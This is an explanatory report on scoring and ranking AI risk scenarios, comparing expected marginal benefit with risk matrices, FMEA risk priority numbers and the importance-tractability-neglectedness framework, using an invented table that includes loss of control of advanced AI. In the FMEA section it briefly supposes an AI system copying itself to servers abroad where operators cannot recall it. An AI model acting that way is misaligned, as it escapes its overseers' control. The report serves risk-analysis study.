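# Blending probability with usefulness in rankings of AI risk scenarios

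## Probability, severity and usefulness as separate numbers

An AI risk ranking is an ordered list of ways artificial intelligence could cause harm. Governments draw up these rankings to plan for emergencies, AI companies to decide which dangers to test their models for, and funders to choose between research projects. The entries range from harms that already happen, such as voice-cloning fraud, to unprecedented ones, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. Because money and staff are limited, entries near the bottom tend to get neither.

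Rankings of AI risk scenarios are usually based on a score, which usually combines judgements of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much anyone could do about it. A single number that combines two or more of these judgements is a composite score. It is quick to read and often what a planner wants. But a low score can mean that the harm is improbable, that it would be minor or that the scorer knew of no way to prevent it, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which. This matters most for improbable but enormous harms, because a small change in how the judgements are combined can move them from the top of a list to the bottom.

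### What each judgement is about

Each item in such a ranking is a scenario, meaning a described way in which AI could cause harm within a stated period, such as "Criminals use AI to black out a city before 2035." Nobody can put a probability on a topic such as "AI and cybersecurity."

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They complain that published estimates mostly measure what a model can do. They argue that capability is a source of risk, so it should be an input to the estimate, and the estimate should give a likelihood and an amount of harm. The EU AI Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission,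 *Article 3*), and its definition doesn't include what anyone could do about the harm.

Probability here means the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a scenario will happen, regardless of what anyone can do about it. Kaplan and Garrick showed how to define such a belief without any record of past cases, by comparing it to a blindfolded draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives an AI-assisted pandemic a probability of 0.02 is as confident that it will happen as that the coupon drawn will be numbered 20 or lower. The number depends on what the person knows. Kaplan and Garrick cite a case from Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that it was safe to reach in, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. The probability should not depend on what the person could do with the answer.

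A probability estimate has to state which precautions it assumes are already in place. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes rankings of "residual risks", the ones that remain under current controls. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts instead from the probability of extinction with no spending on prevention. Either convention works, but figures from the two should not be mixed in one column. A forecaster who assumes that governments will react in time will report a lower probability than one who assumes they won't, even if they agree about the danger itself.

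Severity, or stakes, is the size of the harm if the scenario happens. Harms differ in kind, such as deaths and lost property, and Kaplan and Garrick kept these separate, but rankings usually need one unit. Economists convert lives into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population would pay for many small reductions in the risk of death that together save one life on average. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million.

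Usefulness covers whatever besides probability and severity makes a scenario worth a decision-maker's attention. Its most important form is tractability, the share of a risk that a given amount of extra effort would remove. Leverage is a related idea that applies to whole futures. It is the expected effect of one's effort if a particular future comes about. Some scoring systems also count how easily people could detect or measure a harm.

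The US National Academies make the same distinction between risk analysis, which estimates the probability and magnitude of bad outcomes, and risk management, which weighs the alternatives and picks an action. Probability and severity describe the world, while usefulness describes one's options, so different evidence bears on each. If a filter for dangerous biology questions fails in trials, pandemic risk becomes less tractable for anyone who was counting on that filter, but the failure is not evidence that a pandemic is less likely.

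Any list of scenarios is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for everything nobody has thought of and estimating its probability like any other, counting the absence of such events so far as evidence. This helps less when people have misunderstood the whole situation. In *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, the Substack writer theviolethour compares a poker player, who gains by calculating odds, with someone at the table who has never heard of card games and would do better to ask about the rules. People disagree about how closely AI forecasters resemble the newcomer.

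### Scales that allow multiplication

Whether two judgements can be meaningfully multiplied depends on their scales. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order. Mineral hardness is the classic example, since harder minerals get higher numbers but any other increasing series would work as well. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is a convention. Celsius is an interval scale, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, as the Fahrenheit equivalents (68 and 50) show. A ratio scale has a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on this kind of scale. Money, deaths and probabilities are all measured on ratio scales.

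Multiplying ratings gives a meaningful ranking only if the ratings are on ratio scales. On ordinal scales, the ranking can depend on how the levels are labeled. Suppose an analyst rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. A rare, very bad scenario rated 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity scores 10, so it ranks below a more common, milder one rated 4 and 3, which scores 12. If the analyst relabels the top severity level "10" instead of "5", the levels keep the same order, but the rare scenario now scores 20 and ranks first. If severity were measured in dollars, switching to euros would not change the ranking, because it would multiply every product by the same factor.

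Stevens saw a similar problem with averages, which are wrong on an ordinal scale to the extent that its steps are unequal. He did not want to ban them, since they often gave fruitful results, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject his classification of scales as a guide for statisticians. But unequal steps are hard to ignore for AI risks, because the harm in one scenario can be a hundred thousand times the harm in another, and a rating from 1 to 5, common on risk matrices, cannot show a difference that large.

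### The benchmark: expected marginal benefit

Once the numbers are on ratio scales the calculation is short. Write P for probability, H for severity (the harm) and r for tractability. The expected harm of a scenario is P × H, which engineers often state in money per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. If a fixed budget removes the share r, then P × H × (1 − r) remains. The difference is what the budget has bought:

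**Expected marginal benefit = P × H × r**

The budget may reduce either the scenario's probability or the harm it would cause. Cutting the probability from 0.02 to 0.019 lowers the expected harm by as much as cutting the harm itself by a twentieth.

A decision-maker who wants to avert as much expected harm as possible should put additional effort where the product of probability, severity and usefulness is largest. If actions differ in cost, the decision-maker should compare benefit per dollar. Both measures rank actions by the harm they avert. They don't give a scenario's probability or rank scenarios by danger, so the most dangerous scenario on the list can come last if nobody knows how to reduce it.

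US environmental policy offers an early example of the difference. In 1987, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency compared the problems the agency handled and found that its resources followed public opinion rather than the staff's own view of the largest risks. Many similar comparisons followed. Hammitt reviewed them and argued that ranking risks is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for spending money well, using three hypothetical risks, each with a curve showing how far it would fall as spending rose. In this example, extra money should go first to the smallest risk, which had the steepest curve, then to the largest, and then to the one in between.

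A ranking of risks also depends on how they are grouped. Hammitt noted that air pollution may rank high as a single entry, but if it is split into ozone, particulates and carbon monoxide, some of the parts will rank high and others low. "Loss of control of AI" could also be one entry or ten. Ranking actions avoids this problem, at least in principle, because an analyst can assess each action separately and group those that are about equally cost-effective. However, it requires much more information, including what each countermeasure costs, how well it works and which other risks it makes worse. Hammitt accepted ranking risks as a shortcut where the biggest risks are also the ones that money reduces fastest.

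In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated a planner choosing which risks to reduce with limited funds. Simple formulas for the size of a risk, such as probability times impact, achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible for the same money. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except when the budget covered very few risks. These percentages do not carry over to AI risks, because Cox drew the components of each risk independently and uniformly, and AI risks are nothing like that. The reason for the gap still applies, because a planner cannot find the cheap reductions with a formula that leaves out what each reduction costs and how much it lowers the risk.

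Even a ranking by benefit per dollar can mislead a cautious planner, according to Cox (2009) in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*. Projects that depend on the same uncertain assumption can succeed or fail together, so a planner who works down the list from the top may choose projects that all fail at once. Cox advises choosing the set as a whole, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

Two cost-benefit studies of catastrophe apply the formula. In one, Jones asks what share of national income should go to preventing extinction by AI. The optimal ratio of prevention spending to consumption is the effectiveness of spending times the risk times the value of the lives at stake. If the risk is 1%, a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, and spending 1% more on prevention lowers the risk by only 0.01% of its current level, the ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones's full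 model, which makes less pessimistic assumptions about effectiveness, gives 15.8% of GDP.

Low tractability can also bring the model's spending figure to zero. In Jones's central case, half the risk is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that portion. If the initial risk is lowered to 0.5% and a year's GDP removes only a quarter of the removable portion, the model gives no spending, although extinction is as bad as in the central case.

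Shulman and Thornley do the calculation in dollars for the US government. Building on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they estimate about a 1.85% chance over a decade of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI. They judge that precautions costing under $400 billion would lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points, which makes r about 0.05. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, and after a steep discount because the benefit may come late, the saving is worth $646 billion, well above the cost. The weakest input is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds that fit present evidence, and to grant that the precautions would avert a catastrophe in one out of every thousand. This is a judgement about tractability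 with no trial or record behind it, though it seems modest, and a reader who doubts it can substitute a different number.

### A running example

The five scenarios below and their numbers are invented to compare the results of different scoring methods on the same inputs. H is in billions of dollars, and r is the share of the risk that a fixed budget, the same for every row, would remove.

| Scenario | P | H ($ billion) | r | Expected harm (P × H) | Expected marginal benefit (P × H × r) |
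|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Mass AI fraud | 0.9 | 50 | 0.10 | 45 | 4.5 |
| B. Grid cyberattack | 0.2 | 500 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| C. AI-assisted pandemic | 0.02 | 20,000 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 |
| D. Loss of control of advanced AI | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 10,000 | 50 |
| E. Biased hiring software | 0.95 | 5 | 0.30 | 4.75 | 1.4 |

In row C, a 2% chance of losing $20,000 billion is an expected harm of $400 billion. The budget would remove a twentieth of that, or $20 billion. If the budget were $10 billion, it would be worth spending only on C or D.

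The larger harms look less fanciful beside real estimates. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, not far below the $20 trillion in row C. Their method values each death at $7 million, so the deaths of five in every nine Americans would amount to about $1,300 trillion, more than the harm in row D.

Expected harm and expected marginal benefit both give the order D, C, B, A, E. Probability alone gives the reverse order. Tractability is also higher for E than for D, since the budget would remove 30% of the harm from biased hiring software (E) but only 0.5% of the risk from loss of control (D). But expected harm is about 2,100 times larger in D than in E, while tractability is only 60 times smaller, so D still ranks first on expected marginal benefit.

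Some of these rankings would change more easily than others. If the budget removed 12% of AI fraud instead of 10%, A would pass B. D would drop behind C if its probability were below 0.4%, or if the budget removed less than 0.2% of the risk. If someone had already spent one budget on D and used up the easiest precautions, a second could remove less than 0.2%, and it should then go to C.

Kaplan and Garrick would have disliked the expected-harm column, because they thought it misleading to call risk "probability times consequence" when that product equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance. In the table, biased hiring software has an expected harm of $4.75 billion, and a loss of control with a probability of about one in 210,000 would have the same. They wanted decision-makers to look at the whole curve of probability against damage, and warned that reducing it to one number loses a great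 deal of information. Showing P and H next to their product partly answers this objection. People also dispute whether anyone should base a budget on a probability like 0.01, which no past frequency supports.

A planner who accepts the inputs should keep the order D, C, B, A, E. People combine the same judgements in many other ways, from ratings on a matrix to scores with an extra factor for tractability. Some of these methods put a smaller risk above a larger one, which is called a rank reversal. The rest of this report covers which methods keep the order, which change it, and why.

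## How risk matrices rank likelihood and severity

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each scenario goes into one cell, and the cell's number or color gives the scenario's priority. The matrix is probably the most familiar composite score. Standards bodies recommend it, and hospitals, oil companies and governments use it. It is also spreading to hazard warnings. In that setting, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) points to "potentially perverse warning outcomes" and a lack of objective checks on the results.

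### From two ratings to one color

*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes the procedure. A risk matrix divides likelihood and severity into numbered bands, usually four or five of each. Experts choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each risk, which places it in a cell. A formula, most often multiplication, turns the two band numbers into a score. The cells are then grouped by color. Green usually means that a risk is acceptable, yellow that it needs watching, and red that it must be reduced.

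Wall found no guidance on which formula to use for combining likelihood and severity, and the choice can change the ranking. A US Army matrix that Wall reproduces has five levels of likelihood and four of severity. Its scores fit a weighted sum, 0.4 times the likelihood level plus 0.6 times the severity. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, just above an almost certain but negligible event, which scores 2.6. Multiplying the same levels gives the catastrophe 4 and the negligible event 5.

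Suppose an analyst puts the running example on a matrix with five bands on each axis, dividing likelihood at 5, 20, 50 and 80%, and severity at $10 billion, $100 billion, $1,000 billion and $10,000 billion. A value exactly on a boundary goes into the higher band, and the score is the product of the two band numbers.

| Scenario | Likelihood band | Severity band | Matrix score | Expected harm ($ billion) |
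|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Mass AI fraud | 5 | 2 | 10 | 45 |
| B. Grid cyberattack | 3 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| C. AI-assisted pandemic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 400 |
| D. Loss of control of advanced AI | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10,000 |
| E. Biased hiring software | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.75 |

The matrix ranks AI fraud first, although its expected harm is the second smallest, after biased hiring software. Loss of control ties for last place with biased hiring software, although its expected harm is about 2,100 times as large. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls such ties range compression, where risks of very different size get the same rating. The matrix also produces rank reversals, scoring fraud and the grid attack above the pandemic, which has a larger expected harm than either.

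The outermost bands cause the compression here. The top severity band has no upper limit, so it holds both the pandemic and a loss of control that would do fifty times as much harm. The lowest likelihood band runs from 5% down to zero, so loss of control would score 5 whether its probability were 4% or one in a billion. If that probability were below about one in 210,000, loss of control would have a smaller expected harm than the hiring software, and giving the two the same score would overrate it.

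A small change in probability that crosses the boundary between two bands can affect a scenario's score more than a large change within one band. The grid attack has a probability of exactly 20%. If the analyst lowered that to 19%, its expected harm would fall by a twentieth, but its score would fall by a third, from 9 to 6.

Severity bands are also hard to assign when the harm is uncertain. Suppose a scenario has a 90% chance of doing $200 billion of harm and a 10% chance of doing $100,000 billion. The typical outcome belongs in band 3, but the average, $10,180 billion, belongs in band 5. Cox argues that nobody can settle such cases objectively, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. This problem often arises with AI because a single label such as "loss of control" can cover anything from an expensive outage to human extinction.

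### What a consistent matrix would look like

A designer could try to remove these errors by choosing the colors more carefully. Cox worked out how far that can go, for a matrix whose axes both run from 0 to 1 in equal bands and where the true size of a risk is likelihood times severity. Cox set three requirements:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
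- **Betweenness:** a risk whose likelihood and severity both rise cannot pass from green to red without crossing a cell of some other color.
- **Consistent coloring:** risks of equal size get the same color. No grid can fully achieve this, because the lines that join equal risks are curves and the cell borders are straight, so Cox demands it only for red and green.

Cox's conditions leave the designer of a risk matrix very little freedom. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the proof, which starts with a red cell and a green cell that share an edge. The curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge slopes downward, so it passes through both cells. Some points in the green cell then lie above the curve and some in the red cell lie below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones. Weak consistency therefore rules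 out any shared edge between red and green, and a matrix needs at least three colors.

A similar argument shows that no cell in the bottom row or the left column can be red. The curve for a small enough risk passes through all of these cells, including the green corner cell, so each one contains risks as small as some in the green corner.

Together, the three requirements make the whole left column and bottom row green, and they keep red out of the second column from the left and the second row from the bottom. A three-color matrix with three bands on each axis can therefore have only one pattern, with a single red cell in the top right corner. A 4×4 matrix also has only one, with a block of four red cells in that corner.

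This means that if likelihood runs up the side of the grid, every scenario in the bottom row, the lowest likelihood band, must be green, even a catastrophe. That makes sense on Cox's scales because severity stops at 1, and a small likelihood times 1 is still small. But the severity scale in the running example has no maximum, so the cell that holds the pandemic and loss of control contains risks of almost any size, from far below the hiring software's to far above everything else on the list. Neither red nor green can be right for such a cell, which leaves yellow. Cox uses yellow as a buffer between red and green, not to mark medium-sized risks.

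Even a well-colored matrix gives little information about most pairs of risks, because it guarantees their order only if one is red and the other green. Pickering and Cowley (2010), in *Risk matrices*, quote Cox's calculation of the share of such pairs in a 5×5 grid as 3/25 × 17/25, or about 8%, which corresponds to 3 red cells and 17 green ones. This fits Cox's 2008 statement that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs. However, the product counts only the pairs in which the first risk drawn is red and the second green. Counting both orders doubles the share to about 16%. By the same method, it is 12% for the 3×3 pattern and 22% for the 4×4 one.

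These shares assume that risks are spread evenly over the grid. They also understate how often a matrix is right, because many red risks are larger than many yellow ones, although the user can't tell which ones are.

### When the worst risks are the rarest

Cox's harshest criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" if severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common, so that likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. The demonstration uses a 2×2 grid with both axes cut at 0.5. A risk is high if both ratings are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that every risk on the list satisfies this equation:

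**frequency = 0.75 − severity**

Four risks on that line look like this:

| Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Actual risk (product) |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

The product is largest in the middle of the line, where frequency and severity are equal, and shrinks toward both ends. A low rating requires both numbers to be under 0.5, so severity must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The product is above 0.125 within that range and below 0.125 outside it, so every risk rated low is larger than every risk rated medium. A planner who uses the ratings to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk will always be wrong, which is worse than the 50% accuracy of picking at random.

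A negative correlation between frequency and severity is a warning sign, but how badly the grid misranks the risks also depends on where they sit relative to its cuts. If frequency were 1.25 minus severity, the same grid would sort the risks perfectly, because the middle of that line would fall in the high cell.

There are good reasons to expect severity to rise as probability falls. Cox notes that lists often mix rare, severe events with frequent, mild ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, add that people work hardest to prevent the worst hazards, which makes those hazards rarer. For AI, the way people write scenarios probably strengthens the pattern. An AI system usually has to get past several safeguards to cause a catastrophe, and any one of them might hold, whereas a biased hiring tool can do harm once a careless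 buyer adopts it. Anyone who compiles a list will also leave out scenarios that are both improbable and minor. The running example has the same pattern.

But the invented scenarios do not fall along a line like Cox's. Their severity varies by a factor of 200,000 and their probability by a factor of only 95, so severity determines their order by expected harm. Dividing severity into five bands hides most of that variation.

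A risk matrix can wrongly rank a severe event above a less severe but more frequent one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, even though the first happens 840 times as often. The 10-pound spill gets a higher severity rating, so it comes out as a high risk and the one-ounce leak as a medium one. But the one-ounce leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the other.

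Pickering and Cowley point out that many risk matrices would call for precautions against being hit by a meteorite, because the outcome is fatal and the lowest likelihood band does not go low enough. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a paper by process-safety engineers, describes company matrices that ranked severe but unlikely accidents too high and led to safeguards that may not have been warranted. Whether a matrix pushes rare catastrophes down the list therefore depends on the bands at the ends of its two scales, and people usually choose those bands without catastrophes in mind.

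### Tests on infections, oil wells and members of the public

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in real data. They studied 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996, most of which measured how common each infection was among blood donors. They rated the severity of each infection on a scale from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81.

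The matrix still did fairly well, since it rated each infection either low or medium and every medium risk was larger than every low one. Range compression was obvious, though, because the largest risk rated low was about 1,000 times the smallest. To find a reversal, Vatanpour and colleagues had to generate extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of these points medium although their risks were smaller than that of an infection rated low.

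This is some reassurance that the worst case is not typical, but the test was easy. Blood services had already reduced the most serious risks, so the high-risk cells were empty. The bands were also logarithmic, each covering about ten times the range of the one before.

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They kept papers from 2000 onward that both recommended matrices as good practice and showed one, then removed repeated examples. All 30 remaining papers showed matrices that broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, the colors could direct attention to red outcomes even though a yellow one had a larger expected loss.

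One published matrix covered three things that can go wrong while drilling a well. Its scales ran from 1 to 6, and Thomas and colleagues used rough midpoints for the losses:

| Outcome | Probability | Assumed loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | $1.2 million |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | $1.25 million |
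| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | $2.5 million |

The matrix ranks the blowout last, even though its expected loss is twice that of either alternative. This example understates the problem, because the top severity band starts at $20 million. Thomas and colleagues note that the same band would also include a loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

Some companies number their bands in the opposite direction, so that 1 is the most serious and the lowest product comes first. Five of the 30 papers did this. Reversing the numbers can change the ranking even when the risks stay the same. On the reversed scale, the blowout scores 5, the loss of fluid 6 and the loss of control 8, which moves the blowout from last place to first. In the running example, numbering the bands from 5 down to 1 keeps fraud first with a score of 4, but moves the grid attack from second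 place to last with a score of 9.

Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the bands, which changed the ranking of the drilling outcomes in three of the four setups they tried. Their review documents errors in published examples but does not measure whether companies made worse decisions as a result. However, they knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

People can also make errors when they read a matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes two online experiments with members of the British public, using matrices modeled on the UK's National Risk Register. Each likelihood band on that register covers probabilities about five times higher than the band below, so moving a risk from band 5 to band 4 lowers its probability by far more percentage points than moving it from band 2 to band 1, although both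 look like one step.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw two flood risks presented on a standard matrix, on one of two redesigned matrices, or in a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two had fallen more. People with the standard matrix got an average of 7.60 right and people with the text got 7.21, a difference that could be due to chance. People with the redesigned matrix whose cells grew larger toward the severe end scored slightly higher, at 7.75.

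Changing the labels helped much more. In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, some saw bands labeled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.39 with the 1-to-625 labels. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels.

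The participants were mostly people with no professional need to read a matrix, and they saw only one or two risks at a time, so experts might do better. Still, the finding matters for rare catastrophes, since a reader who takes a 5 to be slightly worse than a 4 will underrate whatever is in the top band. But the register's impact scale is ordinal, so the new labels of 1 to 625 imply ratios that nobody has measured.

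### How far the defense of matrices goes

Supporters rarely claim that a matrix measures risk accurately. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) values it for keeping a workshop on track, drawing attention to the top risks, and starting discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the petroleum review, oil engineers defended matrices as good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold replied that using them meant "we are having the wrong conversation."

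The argument that matrices help people communicate assumes that people mean the same thing by the labels, and often they don't. Thomas and colleagues found one paper that defined "frequent" as more than once a year and another as more than once in ten years. Written definitions may not be enough. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "very likely" as anything from 43% to 99%, although the guidelines defined it as more than 90%. A matrix gives a team a shared vocabulary only if the team keeps checking the labels against numbers.

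Julian Talbot also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation from the inputs people use. This is partly fair, because how often a matrix gets the order wrong depends on the risks in it, as the transfusion study shows. But the rule that red and green cells cannot share an edge holds for any inputs, and so does the effect of an open-ended top band.

Choosing better bands is a stronger answer to Cox. If the analyst keeps the severity bands in the running example but uses the UK register's likelihood cuts of 0.2, 1, 5 and 25%, the pandemic and loss of control score 15, the grid attack 12, fraud 10 and biased hiring software 5. Apart from the tie at the top, this ranking matches the order by expected harm. A small change in an estimate could still alter the ranking, because loss of control sits exactly on the 1% cut. With a likelihood of 0.9%, it would score 10, level with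 fraud and below the grid attack.

Logarithmic bands on both axes, with no open-ended band at the top, work better still. If each band covers a tenfold range, the band numbers are rough logarithms, and the analyst should add them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Likelihood band 1 could run from 0.1% to 1%, band 2 from 1% to 10% and band 3 from 10% upward. Severity would keep its tenfold steps but continue to band 7, which starts at $1,000,000 billion. Loss of control would then score 9, the pandemic 7, the grid attack 6, fraud 5 and biased hiring software 4, which matches their order by expected harm.

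The remaining errors also have a known limit. As long as every risk falls inside a tenfold band on each axis, two risks with the same score can differ by up to a factor of a hundred, and a risk that scores one point more than another can be up to ten times smaller. If the scores are two or more points apart, the order is always right. Cells still lump together unequal risks, as Cox objected, but the user now knows how unequal they can be. Since the lowest band no longer reaches zero, a rare catastrophe does not have to be rated green.

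This makes such a matrix reasonable for quick screening, such as when a team has to sort a hundred scenarios in an afternoon. Any scenario within a point or two of the cutoff needs a closer look before the team drops it. With the first set of bands, a team that kept only scores of 9 and above would have dropped both the pandemic and loss of control, and no later step would have brought them back. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend letting a matrix inform decisions but not drive them, which is hard to do once a team has dropped a scenario because of its score.

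Logarithmic bands also weaken one of the main reasons for using a matrix, that it seems to spare people from estimating numbers. An expert who puts the probability of loss of control between 1% and 10%, and its harm above $1,000,000 billion, has made two rough estimates. Pickering and Cowley observe that once likelihood and consequence have known values, multiplying them gives the ranking without a matrix. Rough values give a rough product, but analysts can state its range of uncertainty, and a risk does not change rank merely because someone revised its probability from 1% to 0.9%.

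## Scores that add tractability or detectability

A risk matrix leaves out whether anyone can do something about a risk, which a planner with a limited budget needs to know. Two widely used families of scores are meant to include this. Engineers multiply by a rating of how easily they could detect a failure, and charitable funders multiply by how much of a problem extra money would solve. Either factor can improve a ranking of actions, because expected marginal benefit (P × H × r) also contains a usefulness term. But either can also lower a scenario's rank when the scenario is just as dangerous as before.

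### Detection and the risk priority number

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process could fail and deciding which to fix first. It dates back to a 1949 US military standard, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). An analysis can have hundreds of lines, so teams need a way to order them.

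The traditional way is to give each failure three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity covers how bad the effect is and occurrence how often the cause arises. Detection covers how well existing checks would catch the failure, and it runs backwards, so that 10 means the checks would probably miss it. The product is the risk priority number, or RPN, which can be anything from 1 to 1,000:

**RPN = severity × occurrence × detection**

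The team starts with the highest numbers and stops when time or money runs out.

Very different failures can get the same risk priority number (RPN). Quality Digest (2020) compares one rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with another rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240. The first can kill a customer, although inspectors catch nearly every case before shipping, while the second is a minor annoyance that they usually miss. Older manuals partly dealt with this by telling teams to look at any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

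Easier detection also lowers the score of a hazard that has not changed. A lethal failure rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 8 for detection has an RPN of 480. If better inspection cuts the detection rating to 2, the RPN falls to 120, below the 125 of a failure rated 5 on all three scales. Krisper asks whether a hazard is less severe just because people can detect it.

A failure that is easy to detect may be less likely to hurt anyone, though it is no less severe. For example, a faulty brake that an inspector throws away never reaches a driver. If the detection score were the share of failures that go undetected, multiplying it by the failure rate and the harm per failure would give ordinary expected harm. But a rating from 1 to 10 is not that share, and noticing a failure helps only if someone can still stop it. An operator who notices that an AI system has copied itself to servers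 abroad may have no way to recall it. In that case, a good detection rating would make the scenario look safer than it is.

In 2019, the US and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with "action priority" tables (AIAG, 2019). The reason given in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, slides by AIAG's Gray (2019), was that the RPN weights its three factors equally and cannot distinguish between combinations with the same product. In Gray's example, 21 combinations of ratings give an RPN of 80, with severities ranging from 1 to 10.

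The new tables assign each of the 1,000 possible combinations a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou gives the example of two failures with an RPN of 120. The one rated 10, 6 and 2 on those three scales gets a high priority, and the one rated 2, 6 and 10 gets a low one. An earlier SAE International standard had already played down RPN cutoffs as the main reason to act, and SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced action priority.

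To see how far the two methods differ, Barsalou simulated 10,000 random sets of ratings. Of these, 3,199 had a high action priority, and 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a cutoff that some companies use. A company using that cutoff would have missed 249 of the high-priority failures and had to work on 625 low-priority ones. Ratings in real factories aren't random, so these counts show only that the methods can disagree often.

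The tables also have flaws, and can fail to show an improvement that the RPN reflects. Quality Digest describes a drilling process in which workers sometimes put a part in crooked. A $25 electrical contact that stopped the drill whenever this happened would have cut the RPN from 448 to 112. The action priority stays high, although the engineer who reported the case said that mounting errors disappeared.

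The lowest occurrence rating is a more serious problem for rare catastrophes. Any failure with an occurrence of 1 gets a low priority, even if it would kill people and nobody could detect it. That is reasonable in the handbook, where a 1 means the failure physically cannot happen. But anyone who borrowed the table for AI risks and used 1 for "very unlikely" would give every rare catastrophe a low priority.

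### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who compare whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, often use the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for a research project at the charity evaluator GiveWell. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later adopted a quantitative version by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, with importance renamed "scale" and tractability renamed "solvability."

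The quantity of interest is the good done per extra dollar. The framework splits it into three ratios:

- **Importance:** good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability:** percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness:** percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When an analyst multiplies these ratios, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel, so the product is by definition exactly the good done per extra dollar.

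Loss of control in the running example has an expected harm of $10,000 billion, so removing 1% of the risk is worth $100 billion. Suppose the world already spends $2 billion on prevention and the planner's $1 billion budget would increase that by 50%. If each 1% increase in spending removes 0.01% of the risk, the budget removes 0.5%, which is the r in the table. The benefit is 0.5 × $100 billion, or $50 billion, as before. Tractability in the ITN sense is therefore narrower than r, which for a fixed budget also includes neglectedness, because the same budget is a larger percentage increase where less is already spent.

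Some people object that the split is pointless because anyone who knows all three factors could estimate the final ratio directly. The usual reply is that the separate questions are easier to answer. An analyst can look up what the world spends on a problem and at least compare its tractability with that of similar problems.

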